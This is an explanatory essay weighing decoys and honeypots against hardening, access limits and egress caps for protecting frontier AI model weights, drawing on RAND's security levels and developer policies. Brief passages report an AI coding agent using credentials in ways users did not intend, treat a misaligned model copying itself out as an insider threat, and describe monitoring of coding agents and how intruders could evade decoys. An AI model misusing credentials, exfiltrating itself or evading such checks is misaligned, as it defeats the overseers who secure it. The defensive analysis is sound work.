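# Whether deception deserves a share of AI developers' security budgets

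## Decoys, model weights and the attackers in question

Cyber deception means planting false systems, files or credentials in a network so that an intruder who touches one is exposed or wastes time on it. At a company that builds advanced AI models, the security chief has to decide whether to put an additional engineer or additional money into decoys or into other measures, such as giving fewer people access to the models, capping outgoing data more tightly, or reducing software vulnerabilities. Staff matter as much as money in this decision, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that developers were recruiting from the intelligence services.

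Decoys face strong competition for security budgets. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers what would most improve AI security. Two hardware projects made the top ten for importance: confidential computing, which runs sensitive work inside a sealed part of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read, and a tamper-proof module for storing a model. Deception did not make the top ten. This is only weak evidence against it, because the ranking covers what the whole field should build, including national policy, rather than what a single firm should buy next.

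### Why nobody can take back a stolen model

A trained AI model consists largely of numbers, called model weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research institute RAND that supplies much of this field's vocabulary, concentrated on weights because they combine the results of every expensive input to a model: computing, training data and improvements in method. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

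A developer can't undo the theft of model weights the way a company can change a stolen password, because the thief's copy works without any connection to the developer and is easy to duplicate. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, explained that the developer's monitoring of users no longer helps once the thief runs the model on his own machines, and that the thief can retrain the model to remove any refusals the developer built in. Nevo granted that newer models soon overtake a stolen one, which matters if the worry is competition between countries, but much less if the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in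 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Distillation can give a rival some of the value of a model without access to its weights. The rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accuses six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The requests came through ordinary customer interfaces, cloud providers and a grey market of proxies. Distillers don't need to enter the developer's internal network, so a fake server there would not detect them. The agencies do recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. This is deception in the everyday sense,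 but it protects the model's output, not the weight files. RAND's 2024 list of attack routes includes both distillation and outright theft, so its totals don't measure theft alone.

Unauthorised use of a model is different from theft of its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program query a model. They used it to reach Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, but took no weights. The path stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026.

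### Kinds of decoy

A decoy is a planted fake with no legitimate use. Staff have no reason to interact with it, so almost any interaction is worth investigating.

A honeypot is a decoy computer or service. An AI developer might set up a server whose name suggests that it stores old checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and do no real work on it. A honeytoken, or canary token, is a decoy piece of data, such as a false cloud access key in a configuration file. The key gives no access to anything, and an attempt to use it alerts the security team.

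Decoys also differ in how much an intruder can do with them. A low-interaction decoy only registers contact. For example, a small program on an unused network address can show a login prompt, record what the visitor types and refuse every password. A high-interaction decoy is a fake but fully working system. It might be a real server with user accounts, a job history and a set of worthless weights, on which defenders could watch an intruder for days. It takes far more effort to build and supervise, partly because an intruder who controls a working machine may try to attack others from it. Tripwires are a small set of low-interaction decoys whose only purpose is to raise an alarm.

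MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, keeps a public catalogue of defensive techniques called D3FEND. The catalogue includes "Deceive" as a category alongside hardening, detection and isolation, and this category covers decoy environments and decoy objects. MITRE's companion framework, Engage, covers only deception and related operations, and sorts them by whether they expose intruders, disrupt their activity or draw information out of them.

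### How a theft would run, and where decoys could catch it

RAND lists 38 attack routes in nine categories, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. A real operation would combine several. In the combination that matters most for decoys, intruders get into the network, collect credentials, search for the weights, break through whatever protects them and copy them out.

Attackers can break in very quietly. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which analysts attribute to a Russian espionage group, intruders corrupted the update mechanism of a widely used software product. About 18,000 organisations installed a backdoor with their updates, and the intruders chose more than 200 of them for further attack. Nevo gives a cheaper example, a $180 USB cable that conceals a wireless device and gives an outsider control of the computer it plugs into. The breach of the password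 manager LastPass started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, although a patch had been available for over two years. Decoys do little at this stage, because someone who arrives inside a trusted update has not touched anything planted. A honeypot on the open internet will record many contacts, but most will come from automated scanning, and they give little sign of a patient state operation.

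An intruder on one machine usually has only that user's rights, so he next tries to gain more. He can look for keys in files, trick the user's colleagues into handing over passwords or exploit a flaw that raises his privileges. Defenders can plant a honeytoken, such as a false key that looks like the real ones stored with it. The honeytoken normally raises an alert when somebody tries to use it, but copying it may not. An intruder who collects many credentials and uses them selectively could therefore avoid setting it off.

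Then the attacker has to find the weights. He scans the network, reads internal documents, lists storage locations and logs into one machine after another. Decoys have the most chances to catch him at this stage, because an outsider must touch many things before he knows which are real. The search can also last a long time. The SolarWinds malware stayed dormant for about two weeks before it contacted its operators, who then directed every intrusion by hand. Nevo estimates that they had about 14 months of undetected access. Security staff call that interval dwell time, and the main purpose of a tripwire is to shorten it.

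Insiders can skip the search because they already know where things are. Nevo uses a calculation to show why this worries developers. If 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98 percent sure that each one is trustworthy, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. That leaves a nearly two-in-three chance that at least one is not. The calculation treats the employees as independent of one another, and the 98 percent is an illustration, but even a much higher figure would leave a noticeable risk.

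The weights are protected by encryption, dedicated servers and an interface that answers queries without releasing the files. An intruder may attack the interface or steal a decryption key. He may also look for a less protected copy elsewhere, which RAND lists as a separate attack route. Defenders can exploit that search by planting a fake checkpoint that looks like a stray copy. But a careful intruder may have read enough to know where the training jobs load their weights from, and he will then go there and ignore the decoy.

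The last chance to stop a thief is while he is copying the weights out. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so the transfer takes time and bandwidth, and an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave in a given period, can slow it further. Decoys are of little use once the real files are being transferred. If the thief has taken a fake checkpoint instead, he has lost time, and the defenders may have learned that he was there.

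Some of the attack routes RAND describes avoid decoys altogether, however many false servers a developer sets up. A spy can infer secrets from a machine's electricity use, tap a cable, or bribe an administrator to copy files they already handle every day.

### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

How much this matters depends on who is attacking. RAND sorted attacking operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attackers in the category with the same number. The security levels are cumulative.

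| Attackers | Typical examples | Matching level | Some of what the level adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1 | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security tools |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, rewards for reported flaws |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Restricted software interface to the weights, insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
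| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state services | SL4 | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 | Complete network isolation for stored weights, eight independent layers |

Honeypots first appear in RAND's list at SL3. OC4 and OC5 differ in priority as well as skill. The leading states can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes OC5 as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

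These scales rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation in each category was to succeed with each attack route against an average technology company at about SL1. RAND then assigned each measure against a given route to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on that route, and made adjustments after further consultation. The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed about OC4 and OC5, so the scale is least certain at the end that matters most for weight theft by states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

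RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends its 2024 framework to the theft of research ideas, with the same five attacker categories but a separate set of five protection levels. Ideas are harder to guard than weights because they sit in code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can give one away. A draft by Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort whose contributors include security staff from the AI labs, turns RAND's top security level for weights into specifications. It puts systems with direct access to the weights in enclaves that run only approved and signed code, inside a network with no outside connection. It also counts a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leaves specific measures against that to later versions.

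The lower half of the scale may have become outdated faster than the upper half. RAND assessed what attackers could do in 2024 and warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes publicly available frameworks for AI agents that effectively automate each step of an attack, and the company found both state services and lone individuals using them. One person with such tools can do work that would have taken a team in 2024, but the tools don't provide a state's bribed insiders or its decades of accumulated access.

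### The level developers have reached

RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. It also judged that nobody could yet defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state using off-the-shelf products and standard practice. The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of a decision. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to reach it.

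Developers do not routinely publish their security level, so most of the evidence comes from outsiders. In an undated talk, *Security*, the speaker guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The newest figures come from a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

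Anthropic disputes how the report characterised the assessments, and says that RAND made them without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact level, but the company itself concedes much of the broader point. In its August 2026 risk report, as Faisal describes it, Anthropic places sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws outside the scope of its current safeguards, and says that no frontier developer meets that bar. AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies' security plans, quotes Anthropic's earlier security standard as also excluding state programmes that specifically target the company. A security chief therefore has to plan for break-ins by the attackers who worry governments most.

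## The case for buying deception

Supporters of decoys assume that some attackers will get in. RAND (2024) builds that assumption into SL3, the first of its levels to include honeypots. Defenders at SL3 have to plan for attackers with unexpected access, who may be employees, may have studied the system for longer than its developers, or may hold zero-days (software flaws the maker has not yet found or fixed). The assumption is hard to dispute. RAND counts almost 30,000 reported vulnerabilities rated critical over a decade, and expects capable attackers to hold several unreported ones at any time. In the operation known as Triangulation, attackers put spyware on the iPhones of employees even at Kaspersky, which makes antivirus software.

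Once prevention has failed, the developer must spot the intruder among all the people and programs doing legitimate work. Ordinary monitoring looks for unusual behaviour, most of which is harmless. Suppose a company sees a million legitimate logins a month and its detector wrongly flags one in a thousand. Analysts must read 1,000 false alerts each month, while a real intruder might trigger only one or two alerts. If confused employees try a decoy login three times a month, the decoy produces three false alerts.

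A security team that uses a decoy only has to watch the decoy, while broader monitoring takes more review and can still leave gaps. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives figures from a related problem, checking the company's own coding agents for misbehaviour. An AI monitor flags about 10,000 items a week, other AI models filter and summarise them, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 of the transcripts. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's later report, offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

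Supporters also point out that decoys reverse the defender's usual disadvantage of having to close every hole when an attacker needs only one. On a network with decoys, an intruder has to judge every object correctly before touching it. If a share *d* of the objects are decoys, and the intruder tries *n* objects without being able to tell which are fake, the chance of touching at least one decoy is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*. With 5 percent decoys and 40 objects, that is about 87 percent.

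### Tripwires or a staffed programme

People who favour deception may have two very different purchases in mind. The cheaper one is a handful of tripwires, such as false keys, a fake storage location or a login page that lets nobody in. The team that already handles security incidents answers the alerts, and nobody studies the intruder. RAND expects a developer to have such a team on call around the clock from SL2 onwards. The developer gets an early warning and some idea of where the intruder has been.

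The more expensive option is a programme with its own staff, who build high-interaction decoys, keep them believable and watch whoever enters. The developer could learn which tools an intruder uses, what he already knows about its systems and which model he wants. This could be valuable to a company that expects the same state to try again. The intruder also loses time and may leave with worthless files.

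Such a programme would take a noticeable share of a small security team. RAND's SL3 requires at least two dozen security staff or 5 percent of headcount, whichever is larger, and SL4 requires about 100 people. Three people working full time on deception would be an eighth of the smallest team that meets SL3, but only 3 percent of an SL4 team. Tripwires also need some upkeep, but not a permanent group of specialists.

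### Where decoys would stand at an AI developer

Fake cloud keys are an obvious place to start, because intruders collect credentials early. An engineer can leave them where a careless colleague might have left real ones, such as in an old settings file or a code repository. If the engineer plants each key in only one place, an alert that someone has used it also shows which machine or repository the intruder has read.

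Some of Anthropic's existing controls would help deception work. The company rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. A thief therefore can't use stolen keys from his own computers. He has to work inside the company's network, where he is more likely to run into a planted decoy.

A fake login to the training cluster, the machines on which the developer trains its models, would catch someone exploring that network. The security team sets up a machine whose name resembles the real ones, mentions it on an internal page and records every attempt to log in. Making the machine more visible attracts more intruders, but new employees will also try to log in by mistake.

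A fake weights store comes closest to what the thief wants. Random numbers in the right file format would look convincing in a directory listing but produce gibberish when run. An old or deliberately weak model would survive a quick test, but the developer would be giving away something that works. At SL3, RAND calls for keeping real weights in a small number of centrally managed locations and preventing employees from making extra copies. If a company follows this rule, staff have no reason to open a stray checkpoint, so an alert from one is more likely to indicate an intruder. However, an intruder who knows the rule has good reason to distrust the stray copy.

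Decoys can also imitate the servers on which finished models answer queries. *InferD* (2026) presents a honeypot framework for this kind of system.

| Decoy | As a tripwire | In a staffed programme | Who would avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud key | Opens nothing; any use raises an alert | Opens a fake cloud account that staff watch | An intruder who uses only keys he has seen employees use |
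| Training-cluster login | Refuses everyone and records the attempt | Leads to a working machine with users and a job history | An intruder who follows an engineer's session to the real cluster |
| Weights store | Holds random numbers; any reading raises an alert | Holds a weak model that runs | An intruder who reads the training code to see where it loads weights |
| Model server | Records connections | Answers queries with a small model | An intruder who already knows the real server's address |

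### What RAND asks for

RAND's SL3 includes the "placement of effective honeypots", meaning systems or resources that attract attackers and help alert the security team to illegitimate access. Its example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to, with an alert if anyone opens the files. RAND reasons that no system is completely secure, and that honeypots make the team more likely to detect an intruder and respond before the intruder does irreversible harm, or at least earlier than it otherwise would. Most employees should not know about the honeypots or be able to review which ones are in use.

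Under significant investment in advanced security systems, SL4 adds "high-quality and heavily monitored honeypots", along with other monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. The heavy monitoring makes these honeypots closer to the staffed programme than to the tripwire given as an example at SL3. SL5 includes both, because the levels are cumulative.

RAND ends the SL3 entry with a warning: "The use of honeypots is controversial; many experts believe them to be ineffective." It doesn't say how many experts believe this, or why. Some may think that skilled attackers recognise decoys, and others that companies neglect them or ignore the alerts. These objections would lead to different decisions, because a company can fix neglect by assigning someone to the job but can't do much about an attacker who recognises every decoy.

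RAND's levels list the measures it estimates are the minimum for each class of attacker, so including honeypots is a real endorsement. But RAND stresses that a measure can be listed without the support of every expert it consulted. It left out some AI-specific measures, such as pruning a model (removing part of its network), because there was little evidence that they work. It kept honeypots despite the doubts about them, and does not explain why it treated them differently.

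### What developers have committed to

Anthropic has been the most explicit of the large developers about using deception. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), in October 2024 it published 17 planned security controls for ASL-3, its label for the safeguards it applies to models that could seriously help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One of the controls was deception technology. Anthropic planned to install and monitor honeypots, "including fake model weights", to detect unauthorised access with high precision. It also wanted the deception to be realistic enough to fool attackers and reveal their tactics, so it had in mind both tripwires and something closer to a staffed programme. The plan was non-binding, although Anthropic said that many of the 17 controls were already in place.

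Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, also called for decoys. It required the company to find and reduce threats through monitoring, testing and "laying traps for potential attackers". Anthropic expected this work to include "intruder deception techniques", log management and software patching, and expected to need roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees in security or closely related work. The passage on traps dates from version 2.0, which took effect on the day Anthropic published the 17 planned controls. Anthropic began using this security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

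Version 2.2 covered criminals, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded the attackers who feature most prominently in the case for decoys, namely state programmes that specifically target the company and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. The commitment therefore shows that Anthropic thought decoys worth having against weaker attackers, but it is little evidence that they catch a state's best operators.

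Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the earlier policy in February. The company had found lists of required controls too rigid, and now prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about its safety. The wording on decoys is gone, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, mentions neither honeypots nor intruder deception. It does recommend that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, which includes heavily monitored honeypots, once models pass certain higher thresholds. But Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

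Anthropic still excludes states that target the company after the rewrite, but its explanation has changed. In 2025 it expected testing to confirm that its models would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. In its February 2026 risk report it wrote that defending against them requires security investments beyond what it had achieved. The report lists ten notable controls on weight security, none of which is a decoy. Nine mainly block or slow intruders, such as limits on outgoing data and approval by a second employee, and one, centralised monitoring of logs, is meant to detect them.

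The goals Anthropic published in October 2026 include broad hardening of internal systems and central records of all critical development work, with AI searching those records for threats. They don't mention decoys, but Anthropic may still be running them. Anthropic (2026) says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it removed some material from the public version to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. A company with good decoys would have reason to keep quiet about them, so the omission shows little about what Anthropic has installed. But the current policy contains no commitment on decoys that outsiders could hold the company to.

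Other developers have published less relevant to decoys. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by independent experts, found that some developers commit to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels aligned with RAND's, so it covers honeypots only indirectly, where it recommends SL3 or above for a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes security in broad terms, such as access management and continuous monitoring. Neither company has published a plan for fake weights comparable to Anthropic's from 2024.

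### What US government standards require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a requirement devoted to deception, under which organisations must use technical and procedural means to confuse and mislead adversaries. It is requirement 3.13.3e in *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI*, published in 2021 as SP 800-172. The document is for organisations outside government that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not secret. It is meant to help them defend against advanced persistent threats, skilled and well-resourced attackers who keep trying. The requirement binds an organisation only if a federal agency writes it into a contract or other agreement.

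The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.13.3e*, a compliance publisher's summary, describes three ways to meet that requirement. Misdirection leads an intruder into a fake environment where staff can observe him, as a high-interaction honeypot does. Disinformation means making false claims about a system and its defences, including planting decoy credentials that reveal his movements. Tainting means planting data that will prove a theft if it turns up elsewhere. An AI developer could taint a fake checkpoint by training it to give an odd answer to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on suspicious models. This might identify the thief, but only after he had taken the file.

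NIST also hopes that disinformation will make attackers doubt the value of what they have stolen. This probably works better for documents than for model weights, because an attacker can test a stolen model by asking it questions but may never learn whether a stolen design memo is genuine.

The defence department did not adopt the requirement, 3.13.3e, for its contractors. The federal rule for its three-level Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), reproduced in CustomsMobile's *CMMC Model*, draws on selected requirements from NIST's 2021 edition. FutureFeed's *NIST 800-172 and CMMC Level 3* lists 24 of the 39 at the highest level, and 3.13.3e is not among them. The only requirement the department chose from the same family, which covers protecting systems and communications, is 3.13.4e, on isolating systems physically or logically. Assessors can check isolation more easily than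 whether a decoy would fool anyone, which may have influenced the choice. NIST has since finalised a new revision, but the law firm Wiley notes in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* that it does not immediately apply to contractors.

The omission matters because RAND's advice at SL3 is to adopt the CMMC Level 3 measures once the department has finalized them. A developer could follow that advice fully without buying any decoys, which RAND calls for only in a separate entry on honeypots.

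### Which premises hold

There is good evidence that capable attackers get into well-defended companies, but much less about what they do when they are after model weights. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, although it notes other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Nobody outside the intelligence services can therefore cite a case in which the thief searched for a long time or touched many objects. Supporters of deception infer this behavior from espionage against other targets.

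Decoys have no legitimate users by design, but how few false alarms they produce has to be measured. Backup software and vulnerability scanners open files and contact machines indiscriminately. The security team can set the alarm to ignore them, but an intruder who takes over a scanner can then pass unnoticed. AI developers have a further problem, because their own coding agents read settings files and may try what they find there. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6, on very rare occasions, used authentication credentials in ways the user had not intended. An agent that does this with a honeytoken will set off the alarm with no intruder present. The company would want to know about it, but could no longer assume that every alert means a break-in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has run trials to find out how decoys perform in practice.

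The 87 percent in the earlier calculation depends heavily on how the intruder behaves. If he recognises and avoids nine out of ten decoys, the chance of catching him over 40 objects falls to about 18 percent. If he recognises none but needs to touch only three objects, it is about 14 percent. If he recognises nine out of ten and touches only three objects, it is 1.5 percent. The formula also overstates the chance of catching him because it treats his choices as independent, when someone who has identified one decoy can look for others built in the same way. Researchers have tested professional attackers who knew that decoys were present, so this part of the argument can draw on evidence instead of invented numbers.

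The argument fails against an attacker who goes straight to the weights, such as a bribed administrator. A state that has corrupted the software that loads the weights can wait for the real files to arrive. An attacker who has read the engineers' messages for months may know the storage system as well as they do. The most capable states use these methods, and supporters rely on those same states when they argue that some intrusions will succeed. The better an attacker is at getting in, the less safe it is to assume that he will have to search for the weights.

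Even such an attacker had to get his knowledge from somewhere. Unless an insider supplied it, his operators probably explored the network and could have hit a decoy then. This justifies a few tripwires more easily than a staffed programme. Tripwires cost little and are worthwhile if they occasionally catch someone exploring, provided that somebody acts on the alert before the weights are stolen. A staffed programme needs the intruder to enter a fake system, believe in it and stay long enough to reveal something useful, which a state's best operators are the least likely to do.

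## The case for spending on hardening, access control and egress limits first

A decoy can work as intended and the developer can still lose its model weights, because decoys don't block access. Someone has to notice the alarm, believe it and cut the intruder off before he finishes copying. Suppose an intruder has a 50 percent chance of touching a decoy, the team has an 80 percent chance of taking the alert seriously, and half of its responses come in time. The decoy then prevents one theft in five. These percentages are made up, but all three steps must succeed, and the developer can't take back stolen weights.

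Engineers who build decoys could instead close a route to the weights. Suppose an old copy of a model sits on a research server that few people remember. An engineer could take a week to build a believable fake and put it near the real copy, or use that week to find the real copy and delete it. Deleting it works against every attacker, including one who knows that the company uses decoys. From SL2 onwards, RAND expects developers either to prevent unapproved copies or to search their networks for them regularly.

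RAND generally recommends that developers make the controls at one level mature and effective before they invest in the next, because cost and effort rise steeply with each level. A developer that has to move up several levels within a few years can start early on measures that take a long time to put in place. Honeypots don't qualify for that exception and first appear at SL3, so a company still finishing SL2 should leave them for later.

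The advice is less decisive for companies at or just below SL3, where the Financial Times's sources placed OpenAI and Anthropic. Honeypots belong to the same level as restricted interfaces and layered defences, and RAND's experts agreed more on which measures belong at a level than on which ones contribute most to security. However, RAND's short summary of what matters most at SL3 leaves out honeypots, which hints that they are a lower priority than the measures it includes: a smaller attack surface, fewer people with access, hardened interfaces, layered defences and a secure supply chain.

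### Reducing the attack surface

The attack surface is everything an attacker can reach and try to exploit, such as programs, network ports, cables or the login page of a forgotten tool. RAND cites the security researcher Mark Dowd, who argued that with a persistent enough attacker, exposure is itself the weakness, and it hardly matters which bug the attacker uses.

Hardening shrinks this surface in stages. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a RAND guide, covers the basics: keeping the weights on secure servers and off local devices, encrypting them, and granting access by role. At SL3, a developer moves the weights to machines it doesn't share with less secure applications, and any code that touches the weights must be simple and use as little outside software as possible. At SL4, engineers take the cameras, speakers and wireless modules out of those machines and remove the USB ports or fill them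 with epoxy. All traffic in and out passes through special hardware that can handle requests to the model but can't run an attacker's program. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by allowing only pre-approved software on its employees' devices.

Strict hardening places a considerable burden on researchers. RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail an SL4 review because they depend on so many other packages. A developer would have to put a very large effort into securing them or build its own. But hardening also makes monitoring easier. A device that can do only a few things rarely does anything odd, so analysts have time to investigate every anomaly, which is much of what supporters want from decoys.

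Fixing individual vulnerabilities gives limited protection because attack routes work independently of one another. RAND warns that extra spending against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. An attacker who finds all the software patched can still try to bribe someone. The case for prevention is therefore strongest for controls at points that many routes share, which are the interface to the weights and the exits from the building or network.

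### Working with the weights without holding them

Most people who use a model don't need to read its weights. A customer needs answers, and a researcher fine-tuning a model (training it further) needs to send data in and see the effect. At SL3, RAND rules out direct read access to the weights even for authorised staff, and suggests three ways to work without it.

One hardening measure is to put the model behind a service that does only a few things, all of which the security team has reviewed. Customers send text and get text back. Researchers can run data through the model and send corrections back into it while the weights stay on the server. The reviewers have to consider what someone could do through repeated requests. A function that returned a single weight per request would look harmless, but a script could call it enough times to copy the whole model.

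Alternatively, approved staff can run any code they like next to the weights, in an environment that limits how much output can leave. The last option is an isolated network in a secured room, where engineers can do anything with the weights but can't bring storage devices in or take them out. It suits the most flexible research, but it costs more and is harder to scale. Many existing tools for debugging and studying what happens inside a model need the full weights and, as currently used, don't fit any of these options, so a developer would have to adapt them or move the work into the isolated room.

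RAND would also limit access to 100 people for the capped environment, 50 for the isolated network and 20 for making copies of the weights. By Nevo's calculation, which assumes 98 percent confidence in each employee, cutting a group from 50 people to 20 raises the chance that all of them are trustworthy from about 36 to about 67 percent. That still leaves one chance in three that at least one is not. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to go. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Restricted interfaces ease this conflict because fewer people need direct access to the weights.

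Requiring approval from several people reduces the risk from those who still have access. As Anthropic described its system in May 2025, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. An intruder with one stolen account therefore still has to fool or compromise somebody else. At SL3, RAND also calls for two people to approve each change to sensitive code, with no way for anyone to bypass the rule. SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who controls several employees' machines can't propose a change and approve it overnight. The rules have to bind senior managers too. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the CEO.

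Approvers may stop paying attention when nearly every request is legitimate. Anthropic found this in a related setting, where employees review commands before its coding agent runs them. It judged the review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because reviewers almost never see anything malicious. Requests for the weights are presumably rarer and get more thought, but a second approver adds little security if they don't examine the request carefully.

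### Protecting the weights while a model runs

Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but a processor has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine could read them then. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights and running the model inside a sealed area of the processor. The hardware creates an encryption key inside that area and never releases it. It also produces cryptographic proof of which code it is running, and it runs only code that the developer has audited and signed. The weights enter the sealed area encrypted, and only the model's answer leaves it.

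RAND reports that its experts overwhelmingly agreed this would be a major improvement, although in mid-2024 it considered the technology not yet ready for production. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the sealed memory depends on the computer's main processor, but the AI chip alone should control it. Vendors also don't design against physical attacks, and current designs don't stop someone from leaking data by combining individually approved operations.

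Chip makers need years to develop such features, and Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to approach them during hardware design. An extra engineer at an AI company can't close most of these gaps this year. Confidential computing therefore competes with decoys for the long-term security budget more than for the next hire.

### Independent security layers

RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the developer believes it would stay secure even if every other layer failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if they breach one, they count the whole system as failed, even if the other layers would have stopped the attack.

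An attacker with a 30 percent chance of breaking any one layer of defense gets through two layers 9 percent of the time, four layers 0.8 percent of the time and eight layers less than 0.01 percent of the time. This holds only if the layers have no shared point of failure. If there is a 1 percent chance that one stolen administrator account opens all eight, the overall risk can't fall below 1 percent. The hard part of building layers is therefore finding and removing what they share, such as accounts, suppliers and operating systems. RAND also points out that an attacker with 50 unpublished software flaws is a very different threat from one with two, because he can use several on each obstacle.

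A honeypot wouldn't count towards the two, four or eight. If everything else fails, it may alert the developer to the theft, but it doesn't stop the weights from being stolen.

### How long an egress limit delays a thief

Egress limits work because the files are large. A software limit is a program that counts outgoing data and stops it at a threshold, so an intruder who takes over the program can switch it off. A hardware limit, such as a cable that can't carry data above a certain rate, stays in force even if the intruder controls every computer behind it. RAND applies output limits to some interfaces at SL3. At SL4 it requires hardware limits on all continuous connections between the protected machines and the outside world.

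An open link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer a 1-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. RAND's example for the capped research environment allows 400 kilobytes an hour, or 3.5 gigabytes a year, so a thief would need about 285 years to copy the same model. RAND describes this rate as about 100 bits per second, but it is about 111 bytes per second, so RAND probably meant bytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy 100 GB |
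| --- | --- | --- |
| None, on a 10 Gbit/s link | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 400 KB an hour (RAND's example at SL3) | 285 years | 29 years |
| 5 percent of the weights a year (RAND's example at SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 50 GB a month (RAND's cap for an isolated network at SL5) | 20 months | 2 months |

The last column matters because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. He can store each weight less precisely or take only the part of the model he wants. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size, and preferably less. Later compression research supports assuming a much smaller size. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model 16-fold with little loss of performance, but they still call strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences.

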